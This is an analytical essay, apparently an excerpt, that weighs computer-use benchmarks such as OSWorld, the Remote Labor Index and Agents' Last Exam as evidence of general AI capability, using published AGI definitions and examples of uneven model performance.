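Universe included Mini World of Bits, a set of 80 small browser tasks that ranged from clicking a particular button to answering an email in a simulated inbox. OpenAI compared it to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers use to try out image-recognition methods. OpenAI expected methods that mastered the small tasks to help with full websites later. MiniWoB++, on which LAMO-3B did better in four roles than in one, grew out of this set.

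In 2022, the start-up Adept introduced ACT-1, a model that operated a web browser. Adept described general intelligence as the ability to do anything a person can do in front of a computer, which turns premise 3 into a definition. The 2026 survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* presents computer use as a route to a narrower kind of intelligence. It still makes the bold forecast that today's agents may be a transitional stage toward "persistent digital inhabitants", AI systems that remain active in software instead of carrying out one task at a time.

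OpenAI's phrase "measuring and training" combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that success at a computer is a good measure of general ability, and the second is that practice at a computer produces general ability.

### Two definitions of general capability

Two published accounts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) treat computer use differently. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rated systems by performance and generality. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, and an "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile. Competent AGI must meet the Competent standard on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

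Computer work can provide direct evidence under this definition because people do so many non-physical tasks on computers. But agents have to be compared with skilled adults. OSWorld's human score came from people who were new to the programs, so an agent that beats it hasn't necessarily reached the Competent level.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compares an AI's cognitive abilities with those of a well-educated adult. It takes ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a leading account of human intelligence in psychology, and gives each the same weight. The ten include mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, long-term memory, vision, hearing and speed.

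Success at a computer is only indirect evidence of general AI under this second definition, because one task combines several abilities and leaves out others. An agent could complete the reimbursement claim in *OSWorld 2.0* without being able to hear. It could also write the account codes in a file instead of remembering them. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such workarounds, which they call capability contortions, can hide a serious weakness.

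Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* that it is hard to know what a high score on tests of separate cognitive abilities means for practical work until researchers have checked that such scores predict practical performance. Tests of computer work measure practical success directly, but they make it harder to tell which abilities produced it.

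### Premise 1: physical and social work

Much work happens away from a screen. A nurse updates records on a computer but also lifts patients, and a manager may spend most of the day persuading people. *Agents' Last Exam*, which tests agents on professional work, leaves out sectors whose core work isn't digital. An agent could therefore score perfectly on it and still be unable to do a large share of the work in the economy.

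Premise 1 survives this objection because it refers to much intellectual work, not all work. The objection does limit the conclusion to general ability at non-physical tasks, which is all that *Levels of AGI* requires. Computers can also control physical machines, so the boundary between computer work and physical work is not fixed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, a simulated robotics test, against 27.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, though skill in a simulation may not carry over to real objects.

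Work that involves dealing with people is a more difficult case, because much of it is done on a computer. Helen Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, describes a small shop that an AI ran for Anthropic's employees. The AI sometimes gave customers a payment address it had made up. It also sold metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't looked up what they cost. It could send messages and take payments, so its problem was poor judgement about customers and money, not lack of access.

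### Premise 2: what the interface leaves out

The case for premise 2 is that an agent able to see and click can use any program a person can, even one with no API. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* cites an estimate that 60–80% of companies' workflows are available only through graphical interfaces. The estimate relies on a 2018 source, so it is at best a rough guide to offices today.

Access can make a large practical difference. *The Shape of AI*, a post on business professor Ethan Mollick's website One Useful Thing, describes an AI that did twelve work-years of research reviewing in two days. It was more accurate than human reviewers, but it couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data. A computer-use agent could do both, although it would still have to wait for replies.

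However, a screen, mouse and keyboard leave some things out, such as sound. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* lists transcribing music among the jobs that a skilled professional can do quickly but current models still can't do.

Speed is another limit. Playtesting a real-time game, for example, requires the player to react while the game continues. In 2016, OpenAI's agents responded in about 150 milliseconds over the internet, compared with about 250 for a person, and beat people at a sped-up version of Pong. But they had no general knowledge of what was on the screen. Today's general models have that knowledge but may take several seconds to choose a click.

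Developers can reply that these are engineering problems. They can give a model an audio feed, and a smaller, faster model can handle quick reactions. Legal authority is different, because no interface can license an agent to prescribe medicine or sign a contract for its user. But an agent could be able to do these things without being authorized to, so the legal limit restricts where people can use it and doesn't show that it isn't general.

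### Premise 3: operating a program and knowing the field

An agent with access to every program may still lack skill in the fields those programs serve. For example, it may find every button in Moldex3D, which simulates how plastic fills a mould, and still choose the wrong material or temperature. *Agents' Last Exam* reports that roughly three-quarters of the failures it studied of Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code came from misunderstanding the task or choosing a bad approach, and attributes these errors mainly to missing specialist knowledge.

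Without that knowledge, the agent tended to write an improvised script instead of using the professional software, and more accurate clicking would have helped it little. A graphical program was the main tool for 34% of the public tasks, but most of the agents tested made little use of the interface.

Scores also varied widely between fields. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 scored between about 55% and 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, 50% to 55% in business and law, and less than 25% in education. Some fields use harder software, but that probably doesn't explain the whole range. The researchers suggest that models are also better at some subjects than others, and that the models' training included far more practice with tools in fields close to programming.

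Defenders of premise 3 can reply that an agent competent in the strong sense would have to know these subjects, since nobody could complete professional work in law, engineering and medicine just by operating software well. This reply is right, but it means that most of the general ability lies in the agent's knowledge and judgement, and the computer is where the agent applies them.

There is still a gap even in the strong sense, because *Levels of AGI* includes learning new skills in its definition of AGI, and an agent could know fifty professions from its training but be slow to learn another. Tests that put agents in unfamiliar situations, such as ARC-AGI-3 and OSWorld-Pro, are therefore an important addition to tests of professional work.

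### Premise 4: the Remote Labor Index

Premise 4 in the strong sense needs evidence from real work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test made of projects that clients had already paid freelancers to do. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, its 240 projects come from 23 fields and represent more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000, or about 25 hours and $580 per project.

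Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good. In one project, the client wanted a new version of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, delivered as a 3D model and realistic pictures in two colours of gold. Claude Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were too crude for professional work.

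The first five rates below come from the Center for AI Safety, which helped develop the benchmark, and the other four from Anthropic. Multiplying each rate by 240 gives the number of projects.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
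| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Part of the early rise came from better test conditions. The Center for AI Safety gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised their work and sent it back for revision. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project instead of the usual $50 because its tokens cost more. But better conditions probably don't explain most of the increase from 6 projects to 99 in thirteen months.

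Critics often object that benchmarks include only work that a program can check. The Remote Labor Index avoids this by using human judges, and the Center for AI Safety's attempt to replace them shows why they are needed. The center adjusted an AI judge to match human decisions on older models, then applied it to two newer ones. The AI judge scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, two to three times the scores from human judges.

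The AI judge needed the same skills as the agents it was judging. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and had no textures. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect it.

Even when humans judge the work, the choice of projects limits what the scores show. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over whole digital professions. The agent starts with a written brief and all the files, while a freelance designer also has to find clients, work out what they want, agree a price and respond when they change their minds. Claude Fable 5.2 matches professionals on 41.3% of these projects, but that doesn't mean it can do the same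 share of a designer's job.

### Agents' Last Exam and its different scores

*Agents' Last Exam* covers more fields but relies on automatic checks. More than 250 experts contributed work they had already completed, much of which took days or weeks. The benchmark spans 55 fields, and the researchers count only five of them as covered by the original OSWorld. Rising OSWorld scores are therefore direct evidence of progress in a small part of the range that premise 3 requires.

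The benchmark excludes work that a program cannot check. The researchers would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters", because no program can check whether the result is good. They would accept a task to reproduce an existing game, because a program can compare the maps, characters and events with the original. Reproducing a game mainly requires accuracy rather than the imagination and taste needed to design one. If agents copy better than they design, the benchmark will make them look more capable than they are.

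In the June 2026 paper, the best agent, GPT-5.5 in Codex, fully passed 24.0% of the tasks. No agent passed more than one of the 38 tasks in the hardest group (2.6%). On the revised set of 122 tasks in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a pass rate of 45.9%. Its average score, which includes credit for unfinished work, is 77.4%.

On version 1.1, GPT-6 Astra has a pass rate of 42.6% and an average score of 73.1%. When OpenAI launched the model, it reported 59.3% in a table that names neither the version nor the metric. Comparing that figure with Gemini's pass rate would make Astra look far ahead, although Gemini passed four more tasks than Astra in Snorkel AI's results.

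The next table compares these tests of professional work with OSWorld 2.1, a newer version of the benchmark of long computer tasks. The OSWorld figures are partial scores, and the *Agents' Last Exam* figures are pass rates on version 1.1.

| Model | OSWorld 2.1 | Remote Labor Index | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% | 41.3% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.2% | 21.3% | 43.4% |
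| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.5% | 17.9% | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 81.5% | – | 45.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.5% | 20.8% | 42.6% |

Over the past year, agents have improved at both computer tasks and paid projects, which supports premise 4. But among the best current models, a small lead in computer use poorly predicts which one does better professional work. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 7.7 points higher than Astra on OSWorld 2.1, but the two did about equally well on professional work. Claude Fable 5.2 was only 2.1 points ahead of Opus 5.5 on OSWorld 2.1, yet its automation rate was almost twice as high.

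### Does computer use make models more general?

Models could improve at computer use and professional work together for several reasons. Practice at using computers might make models more general, more general models might be better at using computers, or developers might train models for each skill separately.

The history since 2016 mostly supports the second explanation. Universe's agents started with no knowledge and learned by trying actions at random. This worked for Pong and some racing games, but on some browser tasks the agents learned little this way and had to imitate recordings of people instead. Later agents succeeded by starting from models that had already learned much from text and images. Several of the grounding systems described earlier then needed only a few thousand more examples.

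*Agents' Last Exam* provides some support for this view. Changing the underlying model affected scores about three times as much as changing the harness. This suggests most of the ability lies in the model, but it doesn't show how the model acquired it. Developers now train general models on computer tasks too, and OpenAI says Astra had targeted training for professional environments.

The improvement from Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2 has the same ambiguity. Scores rose from 83.5% to 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, from 32.4% to 49.1% on a coding test, and from 65.6% to 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. A general improvement could raise all three scores, but so could separate training for each test.

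There is less evidence that computer practice improves other abilities. Training on WildAWM's synthetic computers helped with unfamiliar agent tasks, but that does not show it would help a model explain a proof or diagnose an illness from a written case. UI-TARS-2's skill at fixing software bugs may not have come from practice with interfaces, because its developers had merged several specialist agents. Wei and colleagues warned that heavy training on interfaces could make a general model lose some of its earlier knowledge.

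*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* gives a better reason to expect some effect. Computers offer a huge variety of tasks, and a program can often check the results, such as a changed database record or a completed form. Reinforcement learning needs this kind of feedback, which is harder to provide for an essay or a conversation. Training on computer tasks could therefore teach planning and persistence that a model also uses elsewhere, although it would reward only the parts of a task that the program checks.

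Researchers could test this with two copies of one model. They would train the first on computer tasks and the second on other material, using the same amount of computation, and then give both copies problems that involve no software. The effect of computer practice on general ability would be

effect = G(computer training) − G(other training)

where G is the average score on those problems. A clearly positive effect would support OpenAI's original hope. Testing both copies on computer tasks as well would show how much the other training helped with computer use.

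Even if computer practice adds nothing to general ability, success at a computer could still be a good measure of it. How good depends on how easily a narrow system could achieve the same result. Let C be success on a test, G a general system and N a narrow one with a lot of practice. Bayes' rule gives

P(G | C) / P(N | C) = [P(G) / P(N)] × [P(C | G) / P(C | N)]

Suppose that, before a test, we think there is a 20% chance that a system is general, and that a general system would pass 90% of the time and a narrow one 10% of the time. A pass then raises the probability that the system is general to about 69%. If narrow systems pass 60% of the time because developers have trained them thoroughly on similar tasks, a pass raises that probability to only about 27%. As practice environments become more common, a high score on familiar software becomes weaker evidence of general ability.

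### Is Claude Fable 5.2 a "jagged AGI"?

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026) argues that Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because its abilities are very uneven. He defines AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. He acknowledges that this definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most complete jobs.

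Mollick supports this with varied examples. In one, he asked Fable to turn a small USB keypad into a game console. It found no public instructions, so it read the code of two apps that control the device, worked out how to use its lights and knob, and wrote six playable games on its first try.

Mollick also told Fable to start a business that would earn $20,000 in a year and take at most 20 minutes of his time each month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about planned parks and water projects. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to write the first issue. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, thought the plan would have been impressive from a team of MBA students. But he stopped the experiment before launch, so it tested only Fable's ability to plan a business.

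The third example shows what Mollick means by "jagged". Fable recreated a famously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with material on 35 major works. Mollick found no major factual errors, but the first version was dull and the second was a childish game about ringing bells. Fable fixed each problem within minutes once it was told about it, but it hadn't detected any of them itself.

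These examples are good evidence of breadth, because the same model handled hardware, business and literature. They are weaker evidence that it matches experts at most tasks, because Mollick chose the examples and gave feedback on the course. On the Remote Labor Index, which compares models with paid professionals on a fixed set of projects, Fable 5.2 fell short on 141 of 240 projects, so it did not match professionals at most tasks, at least in freelance work.

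A sceptic can also point to much simpler failures. AGI Friday's *Fable Falls On Its Face*, a newsletter post about an earlier version of Fable, describes asking several models how many fingers were on a hand in a picture. GPT and Gemini counted them correctly and Fable didn't. The post's author had expected to need a more elaborate test to show that Fable was inferior to people. The failure shows that a model can do advanced work and still fail at something a child can do. It doesn't reveal a limit of AI in general, since two rival models passed, and the problem may be fixed in Fable 5.2.

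The term "jagged AGI" is also too loose to show how close a model is to general capability. It fits Fable 5.2, but Mollick had already applied it to OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 in April 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). Six months later, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index still matched professionals on only six projects.

Morris and colleagues propose a more exact way to describe uneven ability. They express a model's result on each task as a distance from the human average:

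zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here xᵢ is the model's score on task i, μᵢ is the average human score and σᵢ is the standard deviation of human scores. Extreme values are capped so that one superhuman result can't dominate. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the model's z-scores, so it is zero if the model has the same z-score on every task, whether above or below the human average.

In their example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 on a mathematics competition and −1.02 on visual puzzles. Its average of 0.49 looks better than human, although it did worse than most people on the puzzles. Its jaggedness index was 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47 on the same tests, which raised the average to 1.38 and lowered the index to 0.91. Two tests are far too few to describe a model, but the example shows how a model can become both more capable and less uneven.

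Morris and colleagues also suggest thinking of generality as a floor, a minimum level of ability that a system reaches in every area. A floor allows far fewer serious weaknesses than Mollick's definition, which requires success at most tasks. The difference matters for a computer-use agent because one job usually requires many abilities. An agent that can design a ring but can't see that the prongs are crude will deliver work that the client rejects.
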